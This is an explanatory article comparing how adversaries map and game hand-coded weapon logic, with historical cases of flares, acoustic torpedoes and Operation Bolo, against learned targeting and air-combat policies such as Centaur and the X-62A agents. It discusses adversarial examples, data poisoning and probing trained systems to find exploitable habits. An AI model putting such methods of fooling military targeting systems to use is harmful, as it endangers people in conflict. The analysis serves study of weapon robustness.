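# Exploiting Hand-Coded Weapons and Learned Autonomous Policies: Where the Historical Analogy Holds and Where It Fails

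## What is the difference between hand-coded logic and a learned policy?

An autonomous weapon carries out part of its task, such as finding a target, steering towards it or deciding when to fire, without a person directing each step. Homing torpedoes did this in the Second World War. For decades afterwards, people specified the behaviour of such weapons in advance, as circuits, software or written procedures for a crew. More recently, engineers have begun to produce part of the behaviour by training a mathematical model, which they adjust on examples or in simulated combat until it performs well enough. They choose the model's inputs and how to score its outputs, but they do not write the rule that connects the two.

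A missile that steers towards the hottest point in its field of view follows a rule that fits in one sentence. An adversary who works out that rule knows that a burning flare may draw the missile away, as aircrews discovered. A small attack drone might instead use camera software trained on thousands of pictures of vehicles. Something will fool the drone too, but neither it nor its makers' files contain a written rule for what counts as a tank, so the adversary has no such rule to work out. They have to try things such as a net, a coat of paint or a plywood dummy on the drone or a copy of it, and watch what happens. Informed people disagree about whether this leaves the adversary better or worse off than with the missile.

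### One task, written and trained

In machine learning, a policy is a function from observations to actions. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio et al., 2025) defines it as $\pi(a \mid o)$, the probability that an aircraft takes action $a$ given observation $o$. This definition doesn't require training, so the heat-seeking missile's short set of hand-coded rules is also a policy. People specify hand-coded logic as explicit rules, whereas training sets the parameters of a learned policy.

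Suppose a ship's gun must engage or ignore each object on its radar, and that the radar supplies three facts about the object: whether it answers with a valid friend code, how fast it flies and how far away it is. An engineer might write the following, where the first rule that applies settles the matter (the numbers are invented):

```
1. If the object returns a valid friend code, ignore it.
2. If it is slower than 50 metres per second, ignore it.
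3. If it is within 10 kilometres, engage it; otherwise ignore it.
```

Anyone who has the rules can read exactly what the gun will do. The owner (the side that fields the gun) can check them against its doctrine, and may notice that a hovering attack helicopter falls under rule 2. An adversary who obtains or guesses the rules will notice this too, and will also know that a drone flying at 45 metres per second is safe from every gun of this type, at any distance, until someone changes the speed threshold.

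The trained version is a small neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers in it. Put the three facts into a list $x$, compute

$$s=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{j=1}^{8}v_j\tanh(w_j\cdot x+c_j)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and let the gun engage whenever $s$ exceeds 0.5. Each $w_j$ holds three numbers, so the formula contains 24 + 8 + 8 + 1 = 41 of them. These are the weights. (Strictly, some are weights and some are biases, but the short name is usual.)

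At first the weights are random, so the answers are useless. The engineers collect a few thousand recorded radar tracks that experts have labeled with the right answer. They run each track through the formula, measure how far $s$ is from the experts' answer, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds the answers mostly match the experts', and the engineers freeze the weights and install them.

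Anyone with a pocket calculator can use the 41 numbers to work out the answer for any object, but it is hard to tell much from the numbers alone. None of them is a speed limit. Each of the eight terms mixes friend code, speed and distance, so the speed at which the answer changes might be 52 metres per second at nine kilometres and 41 metres per second at three, and the only way to find this out is to run the formula at both distances. The formula also returns an answer where the recorded tracks contained no examples, such as for a very fast object with a valid friend code at close range. No engineer chose that answer, and perhaps none has ever looked at it.

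The difference in readability between hand-coded logic and a learned policy is a matter of degree, though it is very large for systems that work on images. A frozen network with three inputs is no more random than the three rules, since the same input always gives the same score. It is also small enough to tabulate. Two hundred speeds, two hundred distances and two states of the friend code make 80,000 cases, which a laptop can easily handle. Hand-coded software, meanwhile, can grow until no single engineer understands all of it. But a table becomes impossible when the input is a picture, because even a modest camera frame of 640 by 480 has 307,200 pixels and nobody can list all the pictures it might contain. A hand-written rule for the same frame ("find the brightest pixel and steer towards it") is still short.

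Weapons use trained models in two roles. In learned perception, a model detects or classifies objects and passes the result to other software, which may be hand-coded. For example, the model might output "truck, lower left", and ordinary code would then steer the weapon. A learned decision policy chooses the weapon's actions. Engineers usually produce one by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to raise a score, without an expert labeling the correct actions.

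Even a learned decision policy contains a good deal of human writing. In the simulated dogfights of Selmonaj and colleagues, each aircraft has three low-level policies, for engaging, attacking and defending, and a commander policy that switches between them. The researchers chose those three from their knowledge of air combat and wrote the scoring by hand. Under the attack policy, an aircraft earns between 1 and 10 points for a kill, with more points the more squarely it is pointing at its target, and loses 5 points for its own destruction and 0.1 for every shot. It trains against opponents of rising difficulty: an aircraft that flies to random points, one that targets the learner, a copy of the learner, and finally a mixture of the policies trained so far. The resulting link from the geometry of the fight to stick and throttle is stored in a network whose layers are 200 units wide, and the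 connection between two such layers alone holds 40,000 weights. An opponent who had only the scoring formulas would learn something useful, that they favour a position behind the enemy, but not which way one of these aircraft will roll in a particular encounter.

### Mapping, gaming and access

Mapping a system means finding out how it responds to different inputs. Gaming it means using that knowledge to make it act against its owner's interest. If the adversary flies decoys past the ship's gun at various speeds to see which ones draw fire, that is mapping; sending the real attack at a speed that drew none is gaming. (Game theorists measure how much gaming a policy permits by its exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against it than against optimal play.)

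How an adversary maps the policy depends on their access. With white-box access, they have the weights, so they can compute the policy's output for any input without running the weapon. They can also use calculus to work backwards to a small change in the input that flips the output. With grey-box access, they can run the system on inputs of their choice but can't see the weights, as an engineer might with a captured drone that has encrypted memory and is set up on a test bench. With black-box access, they see only outward behaviour, which in a war may mean noting what the gun fired at and losing a decoy or an aircraft each time.

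The adversary's level of access hardly matters for the three written rules. An adversary who suspects a speed threshold between 0 and 300 metres per second can locate it to within 5 metres per second in six flights inside the gun's range, each halving the remaining interval. The result holds at every distance. Against the network, the same six flights find the speed at which the decision changes, but only for one distance.

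### What present weapons contain

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that neither policymakers nor machine-learning researchers distinguish clearly between conventional autonomous weapons and those that use modern AI, and that existing treaties do not make the distinction at all. One reason may be that a single weapon usually combines hand-coded and learned parts, most often a trained detector inside hand-coded navigation and mission software. The drone follows waypoints using satellite positioning and inertial sensors. Near the target, the detector processes each camera frame and outputs a box and a label. A hand-written control loop steers the drone to keep the box centred, and other hand-written conditions determine when the warhead arms.

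The Ukrainian accounts in *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Kyiv news agency UNN, broadly fit this pattern. Jammers block satellite navigation and break the link between drone and operator, so software takes over some of the operator's work. The operator can first guide the drone to the right area, and the drone then searches for the target by itself. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, describes a computer that compares camera images with preloaded examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces accordingly. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the arms maker Fire Point, says her company compares the view from the drone with a map to make the last correction, and that a person should still make the final decision.

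Descriptions like these do not show how much of the drone's software is trained. A drone can match the ground against a stored map using hand-written image-comparison code, with no training. A trained detector does not need to store the tank photographs it was trained on, because training has already used them to set its weights. An adversary watching the drone cannot easily tell whether it is running hand-written code or a trained model.

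The hand-coded parts remain open to the old methods. If a drone reaches its target area by satellite navigation, jamming or faking the satellite signal works on it much as it would on a drone with no detector, and the detector cannot find the target if the drone arrives in the wrong place. One expert in UNN's article says that electronic warfare cannot, in a certain sense, confuse a drone with AI, since it carries on with its program. That seems fair for the last stretch of the flight, when the drone steers by camera. But for the long stretch before it, the same article gives the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone, suffers an error on the way and becomes a danger to friendly troops or civilians.

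By the autumn of 2026, both sides of that war were using learned perception in combat. *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relays an account by Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who is responsible for air defence in the command of Ukraine's air force. He says that Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 attack drones carry machine vision that can recognise and follow targets. He also believes that Russia uses AI to plan its raids, but concedes that the extent is hard to judge. Ukraine's air force says that automatic gun turrets with computer vision have made their first interceptions, some of them against the jet-powered Geran-5. A serviceman said that in one case about 50 rounds were enough to bring down a Geran. These are wartime statements from one side. They establish reasonably well that trained detectors are in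 the field, but provide almost no evidence of how well those detectors withstand an enemy's attempts to deceive them.

### Policies that fly the aircraft

Learned policies that choose an aircraft's manoeuvres have flown mostly in trials. The best-known American testbed is the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. According to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*, algorithms began flying it in close-range dogfights in 2023, including against an F-16 with a human pilot. In April 2026 it moved on to intercepting aircraft using a real sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. An infrared pod tracked a live T-38 jet, and an AI agent (the usual term for a policy that acts on its own over a whole task) used the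 tracking data to fly the X-62A into position.

The live sensor is new, since experimental aircraft of this sort typically work from simulated sensor data, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. A human safety pilot is aboard on every test flight. The United States has also begun to move the work onto ordinary fighters. In July 2026 DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 with an add-on autonomy kit, in which the pilot switches between human and AI control. The programme's manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs in real warfare and how far anyone can trust it there.

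The European counterpart is Centaur, an air-combat agent made by the German company Helsing. It first flew on a Swedish Gripen E fighter on 28 May 2025. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) lists its inputs and outputs, which fit the definition of a policy given above. The inputs include the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and tasks from command. The outputs are manoeuvre, engagement of targets and communication with other aircraft. People write the mission plan and the rules of engagement, so an adversary who learned those would know something about how Centaur behaves, even without access to its weights.

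Centaur trains by self-play, fighting copies of itself in simulation. Helsing's vice president for AI told Felstead that the agent had gained the equivalent of about 50 pilot years of experience in a few hours. On the third flight, on 3 June, it faced a real Gripen D in engagements beyond visual range. Saab (2025), which builds the Gripen, says that the team varied starting distances, speeds and angles and cut off the data from command. The agent cued the human pilot to fire, and a safety pilot could take back control at any time (Helsing, 2025).

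Saab has since flown its own agents. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that one, trained in simulation, controlled a Gripen E in beyond-visual-range scenarios. The Russian site NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, citing the trade magazine FlightGlobal, adds that the agent practised suppressing air defences and that the technology goes next to the Gripen test squadron. Saab expects that the technology could enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. Helsing is developing an uncrewed jet that is to carry Centaur, according to its *CA-1 Europa Autonomous Uncrewed Combat Aerial Vehicle*. Most of these claims come from companies with aircraft or software to sell. In the Centaur and X-62A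 flights, the opponent was a pilot on the same side helping with a test, not an enemy with months to look for a weakness.

Hand-coded logic also surrounds these agents. The Gripen E keeps mission software separate from flight-critical software, so engineers can insert or update an agent without touching the code that keeps the aircraft flying (AIN, 2025). In April 2026, testers on the X-62A tried out safety rules that stop an autonomous agent from exceeding limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Such rules make sense for safety, but if one of them were a minimum altitude, for example, an opponent who discovered the figure would know where the aircraft will not follow, even without being able to read the network inside.

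### Easier or harder?

RAND researchers Waltzman and Szayna argue in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (2019) that learned systems are easier to exploit because even their operators cannot be sure what the systems have learned, which invites attackers to look for weaknesses. The opposing view is that learned systems are harder to exploit because there is no compact rule to find and because the owner can retrain them. Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University makes the retraining argument. According to Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, he calls for constantly adjusting the weights so that the other side cannot optimise against them.

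The evidence from RAND's Waltzman and Szayna is suggestive but rather thin. They cite an experiment in which rotating a revolver in a scene led a vision system to classify it as a mousetrap, and they point out that an attacker can deceive a system this way without breaking into it, by putting the right thing in front of the camera. They open with a story in which an enemy tricks a computer-vision targeting system into taking grenade flashes for cannon fire, and tank crews then shoot at their own side. The story is based on a real event, but the tanks in that event had no such system, and people made the mistake. Waltzman and Szayna also allow that attack exercises by friendly testers and mathematical proofs of key properties might avert the worst flaws, though not all of them. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a US Marine Corps staff college paper, reviews research on two kinds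 of attack. Adversarial examples are inputs altered on purpose so that a trained model gets them wrong, and poisoning corrupts the data from which the model learns.

Shaneman does not firmly take one side. He told the same conference that complex, interconnected systems offer more places to attack, and gave the example of an F-16 engine with some 5,000 sensors, each a possible entry point for false data. Breaking Defense adds that an adversary who sees enough of a system's inputs and outputs can deduce what the algorithm does in between. If true, this removes much of the protection of having no compact rule. Peter Nilsson, who runs Saab's advanced programmes, has made the retraining argument more recently. He says in Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen* that the strategic advantage lies increasingly in shortening the distance between experience, learning and capability in the field.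 Janes describes a wider effort at Saab to develop software that engineers can update in days and weeks. Nilsson has a product to promote, and a fast update cycle shows only that Saab can change its software quickly, not that each change removes a weakness.

Both positions start from the fact that nobody wrote down the rule a learned policy follows. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists AI's "black box" character among the risks for armed forces that use it. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025) argues that militaries should understand how an AI system works before they trust it. An adversary has the same difficulty understanding the policy, usually with less access to it. The owner has the weights, the simulator and the years before a war to study the policy, but has to worry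 about every input that might make it fail, while the adversary needs only one.

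## Why could hand-coded seekers and doctrines be exploited?

Adversaries of older weapons also needed to find only one input that worked, and they often did so quickly. Heat-seeking missiles chased flares, German torpedoes chased towed steel pipes, and North Vietnamese controllers sent their fighters against American fighters that they took for bombers. It made little difference to the opponent that electronics carried out the rule in the first two cases and people did in the third.

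### The heat-seeking missile

Every warm object gives off infrared radiation, and hotter objects give off more, so a running jet engine reveals the aircraft's position. White (2012), in *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, explains that a missile can track this radiation without sending out a signal, so the pilot's first warning may be the flash of the launch.

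Early heat seekers turned whatever heat was in view into a single direction, without forming an image. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Infrared Countermeasures*, designers usually keep a heat seeker's view narrow so that other hot objects don't draw it off target.

An idealised seeker shows why a flare works. Suppose that it steers towards the average direction of all the sources in view, each weighted by its intensity:

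$$\theta_{\text{aim}}=\frac{\sum_k I_k\,\theta_k}{\sum_k I_k}$$

With only an aircraft in view, of strength 1 and at 0 degrees, the missile aims at the aircraft. The crew then releases a flare of strength 4. When the flare has drifted 2 degrees away, the seeker aims at

$$\frac{1\times 0+4\times 2}{1+4}=1.6\ \text{degrees},$$

which is much closer to the flare than to the aircraft. As the flare falls further behind, the aim stays at four fifths of the angle between them. If the seeker can see 2 degrees to either side of its aim, the aircraft reaches the edge of the view when the flare is 2.5 degrees away, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. After that the seeker has only the flare to follow.

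The crew does not need to know how wide the view is. A flare of strength 1 would be a gamble, because the aim would stay halfway between the two and both would reach the edge of the view together, but any flare much brighter than the engine settles the matter the right way. Nor does anyone have to see inside a missile to think of this, since it follows from the physics of hot objects and the fact that the missile chases them. (The Soviet Union did get hold of an American Sidewinder, the best-known early missile of this kind, in 1958.)

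Missile designers responded by adding rules to reject flares. According to *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles*, such rules can use how quickly the energy rises and whether the new source lies above or below the target. A flare reaches full brightness in a fraction of a second, faster than a pilot can heat up an engine. A designer might therefore write a rule, again with invented numbers, that if the total intensity more than doubles within 0.1 seconds, the missile ignores the seeker and holds its present course for one second. In the example, the intensity jumps from 1 to 5, so the rule applies, and the flare may be out of view when the second ends.

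This rule is as short as the old one, and an adversary who works it out can exploit it in at least two ways. They can build a flare that brightens more slowly. Raising the total from 1 to 5 without more than doubling it in any tenth of a second takes $0.1\times\log_2 5\approx 0.23$ seconds, so a flare that takes a quarter of a second to reach full strength can avoid triggering the rule. They can also use an ordinary flare and turn during the one-second pause. An aircraft that turns at 60 metres per second squared (about 6 g) moves $\tfrac12\times 60\times 1^2=30$ metres off its old path in that second. If the missile is about to arrive, 30 metres might be enough to make it miss.

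White's handbook describes two ways in which missiles reject flares, by the mix of wavelengths and by how the brightness changes over time, and follows each with the flare designers' answer. Jammers had a similar history. Some early seekers worked out direction from the timing of pulses behind a spinning disc, so a hot lamp on the aircraft, flashing at a suitable rate, could add false pulses and spoil the calculation. Designers then made the optics sweep in a circle. According to *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles*, this largely defeated the lamps because the seeker no longer had the target and the lamp in view all the time. Laser jammers came next. Each fix worked for a while, but it also introduced a new rule for the other side to find.

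### The torpedo that steered by sound

In September 1943 German submarines began using a torpedo, later known to the Allies as the T5, that homed on the noise of a ship's propellers. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American analysis from shortly after the war, describes how it worked. After launch, a gyroscope kept it running straight. Two hydrophones (underwater microphones) in the nose pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. When the signal on one side exceeded the other by about 2 decibels, the rudder turned fully towards that side. On shots from ahead of the ship, the rudder stayed there until the other side was louder by the same margin.

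The Allies had a countermeasure before the torpedo was first fired. By early 1943 they had intelligence that it was in production, and they were developing similar weapons themselves. They also had a suitable noisemaker, a pair of parallel steel bars that clattered together when towed, which they used to set off acoustic mines. The United States was producing a version for use against torpedoes by July. But the Allies expected attacks on merchant ships until prisoners told them that the torpedo was mainly for use against convoy escorts.

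The Germans first used the new torpedo on 20–22 September against two Atlantic convoys, ONS 18 and ON 202. They sank six merchant ships and three escorts. The torpedo sank at least two of those escorts and damaged another. Canada began experiments with a pipe noisemaker on 21 September, held sea trials the next day and was distributing 400 sets within days, according to Legion Magazine. The Germans, meanwhile, overestimated the torpedo's success. Their commanders claimed twelve escorts, and Admiral Dönitz took this as evidence that attacks on convoys were feasible again, according to familyheritage.ca's *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs*.

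Most of the Allied designs put the noisemaker about 200 yards behind the ship. Sound in open water loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so if the noisemaker is 12 decibels louder than the propellers, it sounds as loud as they do from four times as far away. A torpedo near the ship, about 200 yards from the noisemaker, will therefore steer toward the ship only if it is within about 50 yards of the propellers. When a ship towed two noisemakers side by side, a distant torpedo might head for a point between them, which the American analysts called the "acoustic center of gravity". The torpedo would be averaging the two sources, as the idealised missile seeker does.

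British and American engineers disagreed about whether one noisemaker was enough. A torpedo might run over the noisemaker from behind and, if its hydrophones were deaf to the rear, no longer detect it and carry on towards the ship straight ahead. The British towed two, so that one would still be off to the side when the torpedo had passed the other, but the gear was cumbersome. The Americans calculated that one would do, as long as the hydrophones' sensitivity to the rear was no more than about 30 decibels below its peak.

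Neither side of this argument had seen the torpedo. The Americans inferred from geometry how its rudder behaved. A torpedo fired from ahead of a ship usually cannot turn sharply enough to hit the stern on its first pass. If its rudder straightened whenever it lost the sound, it would never find the ship again, so a competent designer would have made it keep circling. They were right, at least for shots from ahead. The analysts got much else wrong. A prisoner reported that the hydrophones were along the torpedo's sides, which was false. Experiments with a reconstruction of an earlier model pointed to a listening frequency of about 5 kilohertz, and reports of a flat-nosed T5 suggested 12.5. In June 1944 the US Navy captured the submarine U-505 with two T5s aboard, and found that the true figure was 27.5 kilohertz.

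The captured torpedoes also turned out to be 42 decibels less sensitive to the rear than at their peak, so the calculation that had justified a single noisemaker no longer held. But single noisemakers still gave good protection in twenty test runs that October, because the torpedo weaved so widely as it approached that it never passed directly over the noisemaker. Nobody could explain the weaving until after the war, when analysts found that the clatter of the noisemaker's pipes confused the steering circuit. At close range, the circuit needed a difference of over 12 decibels between left and right to move the rudder.

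It is hard to say how much the noisemakers helped in combat. By the end of the war in Europe, the Allies had counted 51 probable T5 hits, 32 of them on antisubmarine ships. Seven of those ships were towing a noisemaker, and 22 probably had no countermeasure. These figures do not give a success rate, because the Allies rarely knew about torpedoes that missed. The towline also restricted the ship's movements, and the noise interfered with its sonar and gave the submarine early warning.

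The only German fix that the American analysis mentions is a reported order that submarines not fire T5s when a noisemaker was near unless they were almost directly behind the target. If captains obeyed, the noisemakers protected many ships simply by deterring T5 shots.

### A routine for directing fighters

North Vietnam's small air force depended on ground controllers who watched radar screens and told pilots where to fly. Halvorsen writes in *Operation Bolo* that in late 1966 its MiG-21 fighters were intercepting American F-105s, which flew much of the bombing campaign. An F-105 loaded with bombs was vulnerable, but an F-4 Phantom armed for air combat was dangerous, so the controllers needed to tell them apart.

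American F-105 and F-4 formations flew the same approaches time after time, according to *Operation Bolo, 2 Jan 1967*, and analysts in Hanoi had learned to identify the F-105s by their radio frequencies and call signs. In effect, the controllers followed a rule: if a formation flies and sounds like F-105s, send up the MiGs. Robin Olds, who commanded an F-4 wing based in Thailand, realised that his own aircraft could copy every cue in that rule.

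On 2 January 1967 his F-4s entered North Vietnam on an F-105 route, at the F-105s' altitude and in their formation. They also carried the electronic jamming pods that F-105s used, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Bolo*. On radar they looked like a normal bombing mission, so the controllers guided the MiGs straight to them. More F-4s came in from the east to block the way to China and keep the MiGs from landing. In twelve minutes the Americans claimed seven MiG-21s, about half of those in working order, and lost no aircraft. Wikipedia's *Operation Bolo* gives the North Vietnamese count as five, still a heavy loss from the 16 MiG-21s it lists.

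The controllers could change the routine with an order, without an engineer redesigning anything. But they still had to tell bombers from fighters, and after 2 January they could trust none of the usual cues. The obvious fix was to hold the MiGs back until someone had seen the intruders, but that would let some real bombers through. The Americans evidently thought they could gain more from deception, because they tried another ruse on 6 January, according to Shaw Air Force Base.

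### Four conditions

The three cases have four things in common:

1. The rule was compact.
2. Every copy of the system followed it.
3. Outsiders could infer it from physics, wreckage or a few encounters.
4. The owner was slow to change it.

Because the rule was compact, an adversary could exploit it while being wrong about nearly everything else. The Allies misjudged the T5's frequency and its sensitivity to sound from behind, but they knew that it turned towards the louder side, and a very loud object behind the ship was a good countermeasure across a wide range of frequencies and sensitivities. Similarly, a flare could work without the adversary knowing exactly how wide the seeker's view was. If the behaviour had depended on many details at once, an error about any of them might have ruined the countermeasure.

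Because copies of a weapon were alike, a weakness found in one could be exploited in the others. Canada could issue hundreds of identical noisemakers because a device that drew off one T5 would probably draw off the next. Even modest variation made this less certain. In late 1944 the Allies learned that some T5s contained a different amplifier, and nobody knew whether those would weave as widely as the ones in the tests. The British therefore towed their single noisemaker 400 yards behind the ship instead of 200. In North Vietnam, training and shared procedures made the controllers act alike, much as mass production made the torpedoes alike.

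Opponents could find these weaknesses with little inside knowledge of the weapon or doctrine. The idea for the flare came from physics, and the Americans could work out the controllers' routine by watching which formations the MiGs attacked. The Allies designed and issued their noisemakers before they had a T5 to examine. Capturing U-505 later let them correct their figures and run proper tests, but they already had the basic idea.

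The fourth condition is relative speed, because an exploit is worth having only if it lasts longer than it took to find, prepare and distribute. The T5 stayed in service for about 20 months, and the first countermeasures were at sea within days or weeks. Exploits lost their effect when the weapon's owner responded faster. One lesson in an official U.S. Air Force history of electronic warfare over North Vietnam is that the Air Force had to keep checking whether its countermeasures still worked and adjust quickly when they became less effective. If engineers can update a weapon's software in days, an exploit against it might stop working much sooner still.

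### When a hand-coded weapon stayed unmapped

Hand-coded logic was not always easy to exploit. When Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, Israel had no electronic countermeasures against the SA-6, a mobile, radar-guided Soviet anti-aircraft missile system with no parts trained on data. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) confirms the lack of countermeasures and also says that the older SA-2 posed little threat to Israeli aircraft.

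The main reason was probably a lack of time. Countermeasures against the SA-2 and SA-3 had taken years to develop, but Egypt and Syria acquired their SA-6s only in 1972 and 1973, and the October war was the system's first combat. Werrell's *Archie, Flak, AAA, SAM* notes that North Vietnam had never used the SA-6, so Israel could not borrow a countermeasure from the United States either. According to a post on the flight-simulation forum SimHQ, little was known in advance about the radar's frequencies, which lay outside the band that Israeli warning receivers covered. This is plausible and fits the CIA's account, but a forum post is weak evidence.

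The launchers also moved, so the missiles had often gone by the time suitably equipped aircraft arrived, according to Williamson. Pilots who flew low to avoid the missiles faced radar-guided guns. The CIA stresses that the Arab defences used so many different radio bands that no fighter could carry enough equipment to jam them all. An adversary might understand every rule in such a system and still have no single aircraft that could exploit them all.

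The SA-6 brought down Israeli aircraft at a lower rate than its reputation suggests. By the CIA's count, the Egyptians shot down 51 aircraft in about 8,400 Israeli sorties, or 0.61 per cent, less than half the rate of the 1967 war. The CIA calls its breakdown of sorties by front illustrative. The rate was 1.69 per cent in the first four days, when Israeli pilots were attacking the bridges over the Suez Canal, and 0.29 per cent after they gave up those attacks. The defenders had kept the bridges working, but the credit belongs to the whole air defence system, of which the SA-6 was only one part.

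The same war went very differently at sea, where the Arab navies fired about 50 Styx missiles at Israeli boats in 1973 and missed with all of them. The Styx was a Soviet anti-ship missile that homed on the radar echo of its target. Egypt had fired four at the Israeli destroyer *Elath* in 1967 and scored three hits, and eight of nine had hit in the war between India and Pakistan.

Israel had spent the intervening six years working on the problem. Its navy switched to small, fast boats with receivers that detected the Styx boats' search radar. When a missile was 10 to 15 kilometres away, the crew fired rockets that spread chaff (material that reflects radar) across its path. The boat then turned towards the missile at full speed, because it gave a smaller echo from the front. If the chaff diverted the missile even briefly, it might not find the boat again in time. The CIA names these countermeasures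 among the main reasons for the change, but they were not the only ones. The Arab crews helped by firing from maximum range and then running for harbour, and a small boat is harder to hit than a destroyer.

The Styx and the SA-6 were both hand-coded, and both faced the same capable adversary, Israel. The Styx had sunk an Israeli ship six years earlier, which gave Israel evidence, a motive and time. Israel had only one or two years to prepare for the SA-6 and no previous fight to learn from. The third condition therefore depends on the adversary's opportunities as well as on the weapon. A simple rule can be as safe as a complicated one until an outsider has had the chance to observe it.

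Learned systems can be judged by the same four conditions. Training may remove the compact rule, but an owner who installs the same weights in every drone makes the copies more alike than any group of human controllers. How much an outsider can infer depends on how many trials they get and what they obtain. How long an exploit lasts depends on how quickly the owner can retrain and whether retraining removes the flaw.

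## Does training make a system's tactics harder to predict?

When people call a trained weapon unpredictable, they may mean that its owner cannot foresee what it will do in a new situation, or that its adversary cannot foresee what it will do in a recurring one. People often confuse these two meanings when they argue about learned systems. Only the second kind of unpredictability protects the weapon, and training doesn't guarantee it.

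The trained ship's gun may respond to a very fast object that returns a valid friend code in a way its makers didn't expect. But its formula contains no randomness, so it will respond the same way every time, and attackers may be able to rely on that response even if its makers don't understand it.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searched for hidden failures in TiZero, a strong trained policy for a football video game. His program divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position, repeatedly altered the starting positions, and kept those from which some other policy would have done much better than TiZero. It found varied positions in which TiZero blunders, including one involving the offside rule. A high win rate does not reveal such positions, but an opponent who could steer play into one would have a good chance of seeing the same blunder again.

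A real weapon's behavior is less repeatable than the formula suggests. No two camera frames are identical, and a small difference in the light might change the outcome when the policy is close to switching decisions. A policy with no randomness can therefore look random to an adversary who can neither see nor control the details that determine its choice. This is an advantage over a short written rule, but a limited one, because adversaries look for tricks that work across a wide range of conditions, as the flare did, and small details affect those tricks much less.

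### What a habit costs

Exploitability puts a number on the damage that a predictable habit can do:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}\,u(\sigma,\pi)-v$$

Here $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average payoff to an attacker who plays $\sigma$ against the policy $\pi$, and the maximum is the average payoff to the best possible attacker. The value of the game, $v$, is the attacker's average payoff when both sides play as well as they can.

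Suppose a defender can guard one of two routes each night. The attacker, who cannot see which, scores 1 on an unguarded route and 0 on a guarded one. If the defender guards the north with probability $p$, the attacker scores $p$ on average by going south and $1-p$ by going north, so the best attacker averages the larger of the two. A defender who always guards the north gives up 1. A defender who tosses a fair coin every night gives up 0.5, and since no defender can do better, 0.5 is the value of the game. A defender with an 80/20 habit gives up 0.8, so the habit has an exploitability of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. To exploit it, the attacker only needs to know which route the defender favours. Someone who watches for five nights and picks the route guarded more often will be right 94 per cent of the time.

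The coin toss is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. The defender has to toss the coin again each night. A defender who strictly alternates also spends half the nights on each route, but an attacker who notices the pattern scores 1 every time.

An even mix is not always best, because being predictable hurts a defender only to the extent that the opponent has a good response. If the northern route is worth 3 to the attacker and the southern one still 1, the best defender guards the north three nights in four, which holds the attacker to an average of 0.75 on either route. A defender who tosses a coin gives up an average of 1.5 in the north. One who always guards the north is completely predictable but does better, giving up only 1.

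A programmer can add a random draw to hand-coded logic in one line, so a system doesn't need training to use a mixed strategy. Training might help find the right mix in a game too large to solve by hand. Many learned policies output probabilities, but for a different reason. Selmonaj and colleagues, for example, reward their simulated pilots for varied actions during training so that the pilots keep exploring. In use, engineers often make a policy take its most probable action every time. This would make the 80/20 defender always guard the north and raise its exploitability from 0.3 to 0.5.

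### Why practice against oneself is not enough

Self-play can leave a policy with predictable habits, even though it trains against copies of itself that could learn to exploit them. In the route game, the two sides can cycle through the same tactics. The defender guards the north, so the attacker learns to go south. The defender then learns to guard the south, the attacker switches back to the north, and the defender follows. Over the whole cycle the defender guards each route half the time, but whenever the engineers stop training and freeze the weights, they get a defender that always guards one route.

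Larger games have the same problem. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that self-play tends to overfit to a single opponent and to forget how to beat earlier versions. An older remedy is fictitious play, in which each side learns the best response to the average of everything the other has done. In the route game these averages approach the even mix, although the latest policies keep switching. The guarantee that the averages will settle covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and it assumes that each side finds its best response exactly. Neural networks find approximate responses, and training stops after weeks rather than running forever. Engineers must also field the average policy rather than the latest one, either by drawing at random from stored versions or by training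 a network to imitate the mixture.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose the training opponents more carefully. The method keeps a collection of policies for each side, plays every pair against each other to fill in a table of results, and computes the table's equilibrium, a pair of mixes from which neither side gains by switching. It then trains a new policy to beat the other side's mix, adds it to the collection and repeats. If no new policy can gain anything, the mix is unexploitable. Filling in the table takes 90,000 games with 30 policies on each side and 100 games per pair. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, found that simulating games takes up most of the method's running time. An air force could not play so many games with real aircraft, so the result depends on how well the simulator matches reality.

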